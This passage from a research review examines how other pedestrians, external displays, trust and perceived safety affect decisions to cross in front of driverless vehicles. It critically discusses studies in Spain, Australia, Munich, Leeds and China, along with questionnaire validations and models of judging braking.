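A smaller experiment gives more detail about the moment of decision. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, tested 15 people in Alcalá de Henares in Spain and 15 in Sydney. They stood at a virtual crosswalk with their backs to the road and turned around when the car was 30 metres away. It then did one of three things:

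- It approached at 18 km/h and braked gently to a stop before the crosswalk.
- It approached at 30 km/h and braked hard, stopping in the same place.
- It approached at 30 km/h but braked gently, so that it ran through the crosswalk before stopping.

A "conservative" group of virtual pedestrians waited until one second after the car had stopped. A "daring" group set off when the car was 25 metres away and had not begun to brake. An intermediate group entered the lane when the car had almost finished braking. At 30 km/h, a car covers the five metres between the participant's first look and the daring group's first step in 0.6 seconds, so participants had very little time to form their own view before that group started walking.

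The researchers measured how far away the car was when each participant entered its lane. The Spaniards stepped out earlier with the daring group than with the conservative one, even when the car didn't yield. The Australians did so only when the car approached slowly and braked gently. The car's behaviour also had a large effect in both countries. Participants entered the lane earliest in front of the slow, gently braking car and latest in front of the one that failed to stop.

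The evidence for a difference between the countries is weak because the samples were tiny, the researchers accepted results at a 90% confidence level, and the two laboratories used different headsets. The Spaniards' willingness to follow the group in front of a car that wasn't stopping is also less certain than it looks. Every participant encountered that combination in one of the last two trials, after encountering the conservative group with the same car at a random point earlier, so some of the boldness may have come from practice.

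Participants generally felt safer with the conservative group, and they rated the same hard braking as more aggressive when their companions were reckless. People were walking out with the reckless group even though it made them feel less safe. As with trust in the Munich experiment, the companions' effect on behaviour doesn't appear to have come from reassurance.

### Whether the influence fades

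People should rely less on other people's opinions once they know how the vehicle behaves. Zhao and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Crossing roads in a social context*, a virtual reality study with 81 participants. Participants had to learn to read abstract external displays that showed whether the driverless vehicles would yield. Some participants decided alone and others beside simulated pedestrians. When the simulated pedestrians responded appropriately to the display, participants decided faster. When the simulated pedestrians' behaviour was misleading, participants made riskier decisions and found the display harder to understand. Once participants were more familiar with the displays, the simulated pedestrians' behaviour no longer affected their crossing decisions.

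All the vehicles in this experiment had displays, so it didn't quite test whether pedestrians rely less on others when a vehicle has one, which is what Motamedi and colleagues cite it as showing. The influence of others faded with familiarity, so fitting a display doesn't help until people have learned what it means. In the early encounters the displays had a drawback, because participants picked up wrong meanings from the people beside them.

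The fading may also occur because participants who have watched scripted figures through several trials learn to ignore them, whether or not they have learned to read the display. Outside the laboratory, other pedestrians are different people each time and are usually trying not to get hit, so there is less reason to stop watching them.

In an announcement, the researchers' university, QUT (2024), described nearby pedestrians as the strongest influence on decisions to cross in front of automated vehicles, which goes further than the experiment. An influence that disappears with practice is unlikely to be the strongest, and participants in Martín Serrano and colleagues' experiment responded consistently to how the car braked.

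An experiment with a real car suggests that understanding the display may not be enough. *The Additional Pedestrian's Behavior* (Hubner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Munich laboratory used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person secretly drove the supposedly driverless car. Its external display showed pedestrians either that the car was giving way or that it was claiming the right of way. The experiment had 35 participants and six scenarios, which combined each message with one of three conditions. The participant was alone, with a second pedestrian who acted in line with the message, or with one who acted against it.

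Participants interpreted the display reliably, but the second pedestrian still had a significant effect on whether they crossed and how soon they started. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, whose participants stopped responding to others as they got used to the displays. Perhaps understanding a display does not make people trust it as much as repeatedly seeing the car act on it does. A participant who correctly reads "I am giving way" may still wonder whether it is true, and another pedestrian's refusal to cross is some evidence that it is false. A real car also gives people more reason to hesitate than a virtual one. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right, but the one on a real road is probably the better guide to a pedestrian's first few encounters.

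### A bystander who never moves

*You'll Never Walk Alone* (Alam, Dey and colleagues, 2025) examined the mere presence of another pedestrian, without anyone to follow across the road. The researchers placed 50 people on a virtual kerb with one other pedestrian, who faced the oncoming car and never moved. They told participants that the car was a level 5 vehicle. It approached at 50 km/h and either drove past or braked to a stop.

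Each participant went through 40 trials, covering every combination of a yielding or non-yielding car, a display that was on or off, a companion in front of them or behind, and five distances between the two people, from two to ten metres. Participants held down a trigger whenever crossing felt unsafe. After each trial they rated how much the other person's behaviour had influenced their decision. Both measures run from 0 to 100:

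| Condition | Felt risk of crossing | Reported influence of the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives past | 37.7 | 19.8 |
| Car yields | 27.0 | 22.8 |
| Display off | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| Display on | 30.6 | 19.9 |
| Other person visible | 31.9 | 33.9 |
| Other person not visible | 32.9 | 8.7 |

A yielding car reduced perceived risk by almost 11 points, and the display reduced it by almost four. Being able to see the other person changed it by one point, and the distance between the two people changed it by at most one point.

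Even the one-point difference may be due to where the car stopped rather than to having company. When participants could see the other person, that person stood between them and the car. A yielding car stopped three metres short of the first person it reached, so it stopped between five and 13 metres from the participant instead of three. Felt risk was lower with a visible companion when the car yielded (25.6 against 28.4), but not when it drove past (38.1 against 37.3). This pattern would be expected if participants simply preferred the car to stop further away.

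Yet participants reported four times as much influence from the other person when they could see them, though the person did nothing in any trial. Asking about influence 40 times probably encourages people to report some. Surveys of social information rely on the same kind of self-report, and their respondents don't even have a recent crossing to recall, so the scores may reflect how much people think others affect their decisions more than what actually influences them at the kerb.

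A companion who stands still whether the car stops or not gives no information about the car, so participants had little reason to rely on one. The experiment therefore can't show that pedestrians ignore people who act. Of the 40 participants who suggested improvements, 26 asked for a companion who behaved more dynamically. Taken with the experiments in which companions walked, the result suggests that pedestrians respond much more to what others do than to their presence.

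### When copying helps and when it spreads a mistake

Copying works well when the person in front has looked properly and knows something the follower doesn't, perhaps because they have a better view or have encountered this kind of car before. In the virtual experiments, participants decided faster when they followed an appropriate example, and crossed sooner when they followed a group in front of a stopping vehicle. Less hesitation also means a shorter wait for the vehicle's passengers.

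But a gap that is safe for the first person may be too short for the second. The seven-metre street from earlier takes five seconds to cross. If a car in the far lane will arrive in six seconds without slowing down, someone who leaves at once reaches the other side with a second to spare. A follower who relies on that person's judgement but leaves two seconds later is still in the far lane when the car arrives.

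A different failure occurs when the person in front hasn't looked either. Pelé and colleagues describe an information cascade, in which a pedestrian sees others crossing and does the same despite what they can see of the traffic themselves. They also describe amplification, in which each additional person crossing makes the next more likely to follow. Suppose that anyone who looks at the traffic misjudges it one time in ten. Three people who look and decide independently will all cross when they shouldn't one time in a thousand, but if only the first looks and the other two follow, all three will be wrong one time in ten. A fourth person at the kerb sees three people crossing in either case, and is likely to find that equally convincing.

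Pedestrians' judgements about a driverless car may not be very independent. Three people who have never seen a particular light pattern could easily all take it to mean that the car is yielding, so their agreement would be weak evidence that it is.

Wrongly copying people who are crossing is also much more dangerous than wrongly copying people who are waiting, because a pedestrian may be hit rather than lose a few seconds. A sensible pedestrian would therefore need little evidence to wait when others wait, but would check the car before following them across. The participants who followed a group into the path of a vehicle that was about to pass trusted the group without making this check.

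A newcomer who watches the locals may learn something useful about how robotaxis behave in a city where the cars have been running for years, but less in a city where they have just arrived, because the locals are still guessing too. If Zhao and colleagues are right that other people's influence is strongest in the first encounters, pedestrians will copy others most when the people around them have the least experience with the cars.

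## Trust and perceived safety

A pedestrian who trusts a driverless vehicle is willing to rely on it to detect them, stop and stay stopped. Perceived safety is how safe the pedestrian believes a particular crossing in front of that vehicle would be, and it can be high or low whether or not they trust the vehicle.

The seven-metre street from earlier takes five seconds to cross. A car 150 metres away, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, needs almost 11 seconds to arrive, so even someone who thinks driverless cars are dangerous can cross in front of it and feel safe without relying on it to slow down. If the same car is 20 metres away on an icy road, someone who fully trusts its sensors and software should still stay on the kerb, because the tyres may not grip. Trust should therefore affect perceived safety mainly when the pedestrian needs the vehicle to slow down.

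*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* uses a common definition of trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because this trust concerns the vehicle rather than the act of crossing, it is not an attitude in Ajzen's sense and fits his theory less well than perceived safety does.

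People also have some trust in driverless vehicles before they encounter one. *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* describes a questionnaire that measures this initial trust and was validated on 436 pedestrians. In a related doctoral thesis, *Investigating pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (2024), the predictors of initial trust include how reliable and predictable the vehicles seem, familiarity, moral concerns about care and harm, and a person's general propensity to trust. Initial trust can easily be too high or too low, because a person's propensity to trust is not evidence that a particular car will brake.

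### Two places in the theory

The simplest way to add trust (T) to Ajzen's model is as a fourth predictor of intention:

Intention = w₁A + w₂SN + w₃PBC + w₄T

Adding trust to the Theory of Planned Behavior as a separate predictor assumes that if two people have the same attitude to crossing, expect the same approval and feel equally in control, the one who trusts the car more will still have a stronger intention to cross. It is hard to say what this extra influence would be, because someone who trusts the car presumably also has a more favorable attitude to crossing and feels more in control, and the model already includes both.

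The alternative is to treat trust and perceived safety (S) as causes of attitude and control:

A = a₁T + a₂S

PBC = c₁T + c₂S

Intention then depends on attitude, norm and control as before. Motamedi and colleagues used roughly this approach, which assumes that trust affects intention only through attitude and control. A researcher can test the assumption by adding a direct path from trust to intention and checking whether its coefficient is close to zero.

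Noisy questions about perceived control can make trust appear to affect intention directly when it does not. Suppose that one standard deviation more trust raises perceived control by .50 of a standard deviation, that control has an effect of .40 on intention, and that trust affects intention only through control. With a perfect measure of control, trust would have a coefficient of zero. But Kaye and colleagues' two control questions correlated at only .291, which gives their combined score a reliability of about .45. With that score in the regression, control's coefficient drops to .23 and trust's rises to .12, which would be statistically significant in a survey of 500 people. Trust's coefficient rises because trust is correlated with the part of perceived control that the questions miss.

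A coefficient of zero would be just as easy to misread. In this example, trust has an effect of .20 on intention (.50 × .40), all of it through perceived control. But if control were measured perfectly, trust's coefficient would be zero in the model that includes it as a fourth predictor.

Another problem with using perceived safety as a fourth predictor is that it overlaps with attitude. Attitude in Kaye and colleagues' model already includes an unsafe/safe rating, so adding perceived safety would count much the same judgement twice.

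### Risky crossings with and without a driver

In *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, Zhao and colleagues treated trust as a direct predictor of the intention to cross. They asked people in Australia about crossing in risky situations, in front of either a fully automated vehicle or one with a human driver. Trust positively predicted intention, alongside the constructs in Ajzen's original theory. In some of these situations, respondents had a stronger intention to cross in front of the driverless vehicle.

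*Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Zhao's survey of 493 people. They trusted driverless vehicles more than human-driven ones, saw less risk in crossing in front of them and had a more positive attitude to doing so. Age and gender made a negligible difference to intention to cross once the model included factors such as attitude and trust.

In the survey, trust had an effect alongside Ajzen's constructs, which appears to support the version of the model with trust as a fourth predictor. But as the example above shows, imperfect measures of attitude and control can easily produce the same result.

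Respondents' preference for driverless vehicles may come from comparing an imagined machine with the drivers they know. A pedestrian making a risky crossing depends on the driver noticing them in time. Most people can remember a driver who was speeding or looking at a phone, but they have no such memories of driverless cars. If people do attempt crossings in front of driverless cars that they wouldn't attempt in front of a human driver, the cars will have to be better than human drivers just to keep the number of collisions the same.

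By contrast, a Canadian experiment found a small preference for human-driven vehicles. In *Autonomy bias*, 1,133 people in British Columbia each rated eight video clips of pedestrians and vehicles at a crosswalk. Every vehicle had a human driver, but the researchers described a random half of each participant's clips as showing self-driving vehicles. On average, the label made the encounters seem slightly less safe and comfortable, though people varied widely. Because the labels were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference. A questionnaire about two kinds of vehicle can't establish cause as firmly.

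The two findings may both be right, since a person could prefer a human driver at an ordinary crossing and a driverless vehicle at a dangerous one. The Canadian participants rated other people's encounters at a crosswalk, where a human driver would normally be expected to stop, while the Australian participants imagined themselves in situations where a driver might well not stop.

Greater trust doesn't always come with a stronger intention to cross. Ye and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, in which participants who recognised the vehicle as automated reported more trust but generally had a lower intention to cross in front of it. Feng and colleagues found the more usual pattern among 589 people in China who watched virtual videos. Participants with more trust were more willing to cross, and those who perceived more risk were more cautious.

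### Choosing a gap between driverless trucks

In their own experiment, Ye and colleagues expected that people who understood automated driving would trust driverless trucks more, that people who trusted the trucks would see less risk, and that people who saw less risk would cross in smaller gaps.

The researchers recruited 603 people, three quarters of them men and four fifths under 35, for an online questionnaire. It included a first-person video, made in virtual reality, of nine driverless trucks passing on a single-lane road at a constant 20 km/h. The time between trucks grew from two seconds to nine. Participants had to let the first truck pass and then press a button at the last moment they felt it was safe to cross.

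Participants accepted an average gap of 5.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.43. About one in ten accepted three seconds or less. If the gap was measured from the front of one truck to the front of the next, as headway usually is, each 9.5-metre truck took up 1.7 seconds of it, leaving 3.6 seconds of empty road. Walking across a 3.5-metre lane takes 2.5 seconds, so the average participant would have had about a second to spare.

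The estimates support the chain, but its links are uneven:

- **Understanding to trust:** Understanding of automated driving had a direct effect of .37 on trust in the trucks. It had another .27 through trust in automated driving generally.
- **Trust to perceived risk:** The effect was −.17, so people who trusted the trucks saw only slightly less risk.
- **Perceived risk to the gap:** The effect was .49, the largest of any predictor of the gap.

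An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with a gap about 0.7 seconds longer. The same increase in trust, acting through perceived risk, was associated with a gap only about 0.12 seconds shorter, the time a truck at that speed takes to travel 65 centimetres. For understanding, the first step in the chain, the difference was less than 0.1 seconds. Campaigns that explain the technology may well increase trust, but these results suggest they would hardly change when people cross.

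Perceived risk mediates an effect if the effect passes through it. Mediation is full when no significant direct effect remains, and partial when one does. Ye and colleagues also asked how participants usually behave as pedestrians, which gives five effects to compare:

| Predictor | Direct effect on the gap | Effect through perceived risk | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in driverless trucks | −.03 (not significant) | −.08 | Full |
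| Tendency to make errors | .02 (not significant) | −.17 | Full |
| Aggressive behaviour | .06 (not significant) | −.06 | Full |
| Considerate behaviour | .30 | .12 | Partial |
| Deliberate violations | −.16 | None reported | None reported |

In the abstract of the journal version, Ye and colleagues write that risk perception "fully mediated" the effects of trust and behavioural tendencies. The preprint's estimates support this for trust, errors and aggression. However, people who are considerate towards other road users waited for longer gaps partly for reasons unrelated to perceived risk, and habitual rule-breakers accepted shorter gaps without seeing the crossing as any safer.

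The researchers also overstate one of these effects by saying that considerate people accept gaps about 30% longer. A coefficient of .30 means .30 of a standard deviation, or 0.43 seconds, which is 8% of the average gap.

The link between participants' perceived risk and the gap they chose is less certain than its size suggests, because they rated the risk after choosing. Someone who had just let several trucks go by might well call the crossing dangerous to make sense of their caution, in which case the choice would have influenced the rating. The gaps also only got longer, so anyone who wanted a longer one had to wait for it, and a fearless participant would have looked the same as an impatient one.

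Ye and colleagues checked their results with a neural network, which can detect nonlinear relationships. Perceived risk was again the strongest influence on the gap, about twice as important as considerate behaviour. However, they included only the predictors that had been significant in the first analysis, so the network could not have detected a more complicated direct effect of trust.

Participants had to judge the time between two trucks and did not need to trust either one to stop. The trucks never slowed down, and the researchers left out a zebra crossing because trucks in China have to yield at one. The tiny effect of trust is about what one would expect when a pedestrian is choosing a gap, and it would be a mistake to assume the effect is as small for a car that is supposed to give way.

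The 40% of participants with professional experience in transport rated the crossing as slightly riskier than the rest did, even though they understood trucks and automated driving better, which should have led to more trust and less perceived risk. Perhaps they knew more about how long a loaded truck takes to stop.

Perceived safety doesn't always predict behaviour in other experiments either. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Woodman and colleagues in which 28 people in virtual reality met a line of four automated vehicles. Participants felt less safe in a shared space without pavements than on an ordinary road, but they were more likely to accept a short gap there. Martín Serrano and colleagues' participants stepped out with a reckless group, although they also felt less safe doing so. In a South Korean experiment by Kwon and colleagues with 200 young people, those who perceived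 more risk took longer to start walking and then tended to hurry. A survey only about whether people would cross doesn't measure this hesitation or hurrying.

### Twenty minutes in front of a robotaxi

Most of these participants judged vehicles they had only seen in a video or imagined. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, instead took 33 people to a real zebra crossing in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. The crossing was 15 metres long and had no traffic lights. Pony AI supplied a level 4 car, which drove past repeatedly. A safety driver sat in the front seat but never intervened, and the researchers told participants the car was fully unmanned.

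For 20 minutes, participants crossed as often as they could, judging for themselves when it was safe. Buses, trucks and human-driven cars were also on the road. Participants rated their trust in automated vehicles on a six-point scale before and after.

Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, but the coefficient for timing (before or after the crossings) was not significant by itself (p = .2). The significant result was an interaction (p = .01) between timing and one part of a pedestrian receptivity questionnaire, which covers topics such as how safe people feel crossing in front of driverless vehicles. People who scored one point higher on that part had .69 of a point more trust before the crossings and .82 of a point more afterwards.

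Because the model includes an interaction, the non-significant coefficient (−0.56) describes someone with a receptivity score of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of one. It therefore doesn't show that average trust stayed the same. If the coefficient is the change from before to after, the two slopes imply that trust rose for people who scored above about 4.3 out of seven and fell for those who scored below. Someone with a score of six would have gained about 0.2 of a point. The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers don't report average trust before or after, and the interaction coefficient they report (−0.31) doesn't match the difference between the two slopes (0.13).

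They suggest that people who were already receptive gained more trust because the car confirmed their expectations. But participants filled in the receptivity questionnaire after the crossings, together with the second trust scale. Answers about the same car given in one sitting would probably agree more closely than answers given before and after the crossings.

In the experiment, people who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians also trusted the vehicles more, as did people who were less inclined to yield. Chang and colleagues think these participants learned from the car, which responded safely whatever they did. But their final model has no interaction between these habits and timing, so these participants seem to have been more trusting from the start. This agrees with the truck experiment, in which a tendency to make errors was the strongest predictor of low perceived risk (−.36).

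Trust probably grows when a car repeatedly gives way, but this experiment can't show by how much because it had no comparison group that crossed in front of human drivers or simply watched the traffic. All the driverless cars behaved safely, so the experiment also didn't test how trust would change if one failed to stop.

### A light that came on when the car did not stop

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) included such failures in a University of Leeds experiment, reported in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. They had 60 people cross a single virtual lane 50 times, walking freely in a room with projected walls. A driverless car came round a corner at 48 km/h. On some trials, a bright band of light around the car began to pulse. The consent form had told participants that this meant the car was yielding.

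In the first 36 trials, the light always had the meaning given on the form. It came on in 18 trials, and each time the car stopped or would have stopped. In the 18 trials without the light, the car yielded in six and drove past in 12. When the light was on, participants trusted the car more, saw less risk and stepped out earlier.

On trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going and arrived 2.8 seconds later. Crossing the 4.2-metre lane at a walking pace takes three seconds, so anyone who set off as soon as the light appeared was still in the lane when the car arrived.

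Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road when the car passed, and the car hit some of them. Only four had been on the road in any of the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past without a light. Most participants had first walked to the edge of the road, stopped and waited for a signal. They started to cross when they got it, and some noticed too late that the car wasn't slowing.

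The researchers excluded seven other people for repeatedly walking in front of cars that weren't yielding, which the researchers considered unrealistic. The results were generally the same with those people included.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues call the response misuse, meaning that a pedestrian follows the display without critically evaluating it. The term seems a little harsh for people who had a written explanation of the light and had seen it work all 18 times. Their trust was reasonable given the evidence, but their mistake was to stop checking the car's speed, the cue that most pedestrians otherwise rely on.

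After the failure, average trust fell to around two on a ten-point scale. It recovered quickly once the light was working again, though not completely for everyone. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car started to brake, and for the other half, one second after. In the next 12 trials, the group with the early light still trusted the car less than before the failure, and both groups stepped out later than they had before it.

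The light failed again on the last trial. This time nobody in the early-light group was on the road, but five of the 25 people in the late-light group were. The researchers had expected the early light to cause more misuse. They speculate that people who got the signal early had learned to use the extra time to check for braking, while those who got it late couldn't check in time to still benefit from it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and the numbers are small.

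A car's signal light can mislead a pedestrian even when it works as its designers intended. For example, the car might signal that it is yielding to someone further down the road, and a pedestrian nearer to it could think the message is for them.

### Trust that fits the vehicle

*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions* describes an appropriate level of trust as one that matches what the system can do, whereas many proposals for driverless vehicles treat pedestrians' trust as something to increase. Pedestrians who trust the system too little ignore useful signals and lose the benefits of the technology, while those who trust it too much rely on the signals and pay too little attention to how the vehicle is moving.

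By that standard, whether more trust is good depends on how much people already have and on how trustworthy the vehicle is. More trust would help both the pedestrian and the car when the car has stopped and the pedestrian refuses to cross. In the Leeds experiment, slightly less trust would have kept 19 people off the road.

Some ways of raising trust have nothing to do with reliability. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* reports an online survey in which displays designed to promote trust did so, and a humanlike display raised it more than one based on conventional road signs. If a display is added without improving the car's brakes or sensors, the extra trust may correct the judgment of people who were too wary, but it makes mistakes more likely for everyone else.

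Ye and colleagues' recommendations have a similar problem. They propose displays that lower perceived risk and education that builds trust in truck platoons, but their results imply that people with more trust and less perceived risk accept shorter gaps, and the trucks in their experiment didn't yield to anyone. Their other suggestion, to keep the trucks so close together that nobody tries to cross between them, seems more likely to work.

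In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing*, Hulse describes theories that people respond to safer conditions by taking more risks. In these theories, each person has a threshold for risk. When something lowers the perceived risk below that threshold, they accept more risk in exchange for some other benefit, such as a quicker crossing. Researchers dispute whether these theories are valid. Matching pedestrians' trust to a car's reliability makes sense even if these theories are wrong, because a pedestrian who overestimates the car can make a fatal mistake without having such a threshold.

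Matching trust to reliability is also hard because failures can be too rare for a pedestrian to notice and still be far too common. Someone who has seen a display work 18 times out of 18 can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it fails one time in seven. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, they would need to see it work about 30,000 times in a row, or ten times a day for eight years. In twenty minutes at a zebra crossing, a person can learn how a robotaxi normally behaves but almost nothing about how often it fails. Pedestrians depend on records from whole fleets of vehicles for the failure rate.

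A collision is so harmful that even a good safety record is a poor reason for pedestrians to stop looking. Suppose that stepping out as soon as the light comes on, without waiting to see the car brake, saves two seconds, and that being hit shortens the average victim's life by a year. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so the early start is worthwhile only if the car fails to stop less than once in about 16 million times. The one-year figure is invented, but changing it would hardly affect the conclusion. Checking that the car is slowing takes a second or two, and it protects pedestrians whose trust is too high, even if they don't know it is.

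Surveys can't easily distinguish well-placed trust from excessive trust. A trust score of six out of seven might be justified for one company's cars but dangerously high for another's. When the questionnaire describes a hypothetical level 5 vehicle, there is no safety record to compare the answers with, so researchers can't treat a higher score as a better one.

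## Understanding the vehicle and its fit with existing traffic

A pedestrian can trust a driverless car to behave safely without being able to tell what it is about to do. A car that slows down 30 metres away may be giving way or getting ready to turn. Motamedi and colleagues added "understanding" to their model to cover this. They define it as how well pedestrians expect to interact with a level 5 vehicle and read its intentions, and whether they think such vehicles could communicate effectively with other pedestrians. In the same survey, compatibility is how well pedestrians think the vehicles would fit existing roads and their own crossing habits.

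Each definition combines two beliefs, and a person can hold one without the other. Someone may expect to understand the cars easily but doubt that a small child could. Someone else may think the cars suit the city's zebra crossings but not their own habit of crossing between parked vans.

Understanding and compatibility were each measured with four statements, and both averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale. People who scored higher on either felt more in control of the crossing, with coefficients of .203 for understanding and .255 for compatibility. Understanding was weakly linked with attitude (.110), and compatibility had no significant link with it. People who thought the cars would fit in well relied more on what other pedestrians were doing (.274), although the researchers had expected them to rely on it less. Perhaps people who regard driverless cars as ordinary traffic expect to behave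 around them as they usually do, which includes watching who else is crossing.

### An earlier questionnaire

Some of these questions come from an older questionnaire. In *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess pedestrian receptivity*, Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017) put 16 statements to 482 people in the United States to measure their receptivity, or willingness to interact with driverless vehicles. They started with five constructs: attitude, social norms, trust, compatibility and system effectiveness. When they grouped the statements by how closely the answers correlated, they found only three groups, which they named safety, interaction and compatibility.

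Nutt (2019), in *Investigating the effects of open versus closed systems on trust*, reprints the statements, and *French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire* (2022) lists which ones formed each group:

| Final group | Statement, shortened | Original construct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Driverless vehicles will improve the transport system | Attitude |
| Safety | They will make roads safer | Attitude |
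| Safety | People who matter to me trust them | Social norms |
| Safety | They can correctly detect pedestrians | Effectiveness |
| Interaction | I would feel safe crossing in front of them | Attitude |
| Interaction | Crossing would take me less effort | Attitude |
| Interaction | Crossing in front of them would be pleasant | Attitude |
| Interaction | People who influence me would think I should cross | Social norms |
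| Interaction | People important to me would not think I should cross (reverse-scored) | Social norms |
| Interaction | I would be comfortable if my family crossed | Trust |
| Interaction | I would tell family and friends to feel comfortable crossing | Trust |
| Interaction | I would be more comfortable doing other things, such as checking email, while crossing | Trust |
| Compatibility | The traffic infrastructure supports their launch | Compatibility |
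| Compatibility | They are compatible with all aspects of transport in my area | Compatibility |
| Compatibility | They will interact effectively with other vehicles and pedestrians | Compatibility and effectiveness |
| Dropped | Interacting with them would not take much mental effort | Effectiveness |

Understanding was not one of the constructs, though two statements come close to it. Deb and colleagues apparently dropped the statement about mental effort because it was only weakly related to all three groups. The statement about interacting effectively with other vehicles and pedestrians ended up under compatibility, but it closely resembles the second half of Motamedi and colleagues' definition of understanding. The boundary between understanding and compatibility was therefore unclear from the start.

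Deb and colleagues also described a crossing and asked people how they would respond. In the version Nutt reprints, a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat approaches a crosswalk without signals. The six possible answers range from not crossing to standing in front of the vehicle "because I know it will not hurt me". Safety and interaction scores predicted the intention to cross, but compatibility scores did not. All three scores predicted whether people accepted driverless vehicles in existing traffic.

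The interaction score could be expected to predict intention, since several of its statements are about crossing in front of the vehicles. Compatibility is about roads and transport systems, and a person can think a city is ready for driverless cars without wanting to walk in front of one. This is consistent with the later survey, in which compatibility was linked to perceived control but had no direct path to intention.

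Nutt used the questionnaire to compare ordinary streets with closed sites such as a company campus, where only authorised vehicles can drive. Receptivity averaged 14.11 for closed sites and 13.70 for ordinary streets, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference would probably be bigger if people worried mainly about how the vehicles would cope with existing traffic.

Later studies have disagreed about how to group the statements. In the French validation, with 584 respondents, attitude, trust and effectiveness merged into one group, while social norms and compatibility each formed their own. A further analysis, though, supported the original five constructs on most measures of fit. *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) describes another French validation,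 by Dommes and colleagues, that found positive attitude, social norms and compatibility. Compatibility and social norms are separate groups in all of these results.

Researchers also disagree about what the labels mean. Nordhoff and colleagues describe effectiveness as detecting pedestrians and stopping for them, whereas *French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire* defines trust that way. The trust statements, however, are mostly about whether people feel comfortable when they or their family cross.

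### From first sight to a confirmed stop

A questionnaire can record that someone expects to understand a driverless car, but not how they would do so. In the University of Leeds doctoral thesis *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, Tzigieras (2025) studied this in a pedestrian simulator, where participants watched a car approach and judged whether it was stopping.

Tzigieras first tried a model in which pedestrians judge only from signs of braking. One version used the car's deceleration. Another used tau-dot (τ̇), a cue that people can more plausibly see. Tau is the time left until the car arrives if it keeps its current speed, and tau-dot is how fast that time is changing. With x for the car's distance, v for its speed and d for its deceleration:

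τ = x/v

τ̇ = −1 + xd/v²

At a constant speed, the car's deceleration d is zero and the time left, which is its distance x divided by its speed v, falls by one second every second. If the car brakes steadily, just hard enough to stop level with the pedestrian, d is v²/2x and the time left falls by half a second every second. The pedestrian can judge this time without knowing the speed or distance, because dividing the size of the car's image by the rate at which it grows gives roughly the same value.

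Early braking is still hard to see. Suppose a car 60 metres away, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, starts to brake steadily to stop at the crossing. After one second it is still travelling at 44 kilometres an hour and is only 80 centimetres behind where it would have been without braking, a difference few people would notice from almost 50 metres away.

The braking model matched participants' average beliefs fairly well, but not when the car kept a constant speed. Their beliefs also depended on the car's speed, its time to arrival and what it had done earlier in the approach. Tzigieras therefore built a second model, in which pedestrians expect the driver or driverless system to do whatever benefits it most. This model captured most of the effects of the car's motion but did worse when the car had almost stopped. A combination of the two models matched average beliefs almost perfectly.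 In a second experiment, it also predicted average beliefs for speeds and manoeuvres that the first experiment had not included.

The process probably goes roughly like this:

1. When the car first comes into view, any braking is too slight to see. The pedestrian relies mostly on what they expect a car to do at that speed and in that place.
2. As the car gets closer, the pedestrian compares its motion with the expectation. A car that should have started to slow by now, but hasn't, looks less likely to stop.
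3. When the car is near, visible braking counts for more than the expectation.
4. Once the car has stopped, the pedestrian only has to judge whether it will stay there.

Many pedestrians wait for a vehicle to stop before they cross. *French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire* cites observations by Sucha and colleagues at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, where 46% of pedestrians waited for vehicles to stop, 18% waited for them to slow down and 2% crossed without waiting for any reaction. Vehicles did not give way to the other 34%.

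Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the first expectation matters so much:

Odds of stopping after looking = odds before × P(what you see | it will stop) / P(what you see | it won't)

Suppose pedestrians notice slight slowing in 60% of cars that are going to stop and in 20% of cars that are not. Noticing it then triples the odds that the car will stop. At an unmarked crossing, a pedestrian who was 30% sure the car would stop should now be 56% sure. At a zebra crossing, a pedestrian who was 80% sure should now be 92% sure. Only the pedestrian at the zebra crossing has good reason to step out, although both saw the same slowing.

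With the same invented figures, someone who starts out 95% sure that a driverless car will stop should still be 90% sure after seeing no slowing. Such confidence may be common. Motamedi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues in which pedestrians expected driverless vehicles always to stop for them. People can base their initial confidence in human drivers on years of crossing roads, but most have to guess about driverless cars.

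### What a display adds

An external display gives pedestrians more evidence, but it helps only if the car's motion and the setting leave some doubt. *Pedestrian interaction with automated vehicles at uncontrolled intersections* (Wang, Motamedi and colleagues, 2021), which reports the seat-costume experiment mentioned earlier, also tested an LED panel on the apparently driverless car. The panel showed text, a symbol, animated eyes, text with a symbol, or the car's speed. None of these changed how long pedestrians took to respond, compared with no display, and the displays did not differ significantly from one another.

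Participants still gave good ratings to displays that were easy to understand, such as those showing text or the car's speed, and said these helped them feel safer. They also found it more useful to know the car's speed or intention than to know that it had detected them. This is reasonable, since a car can detect a pedestrian and still not stop.

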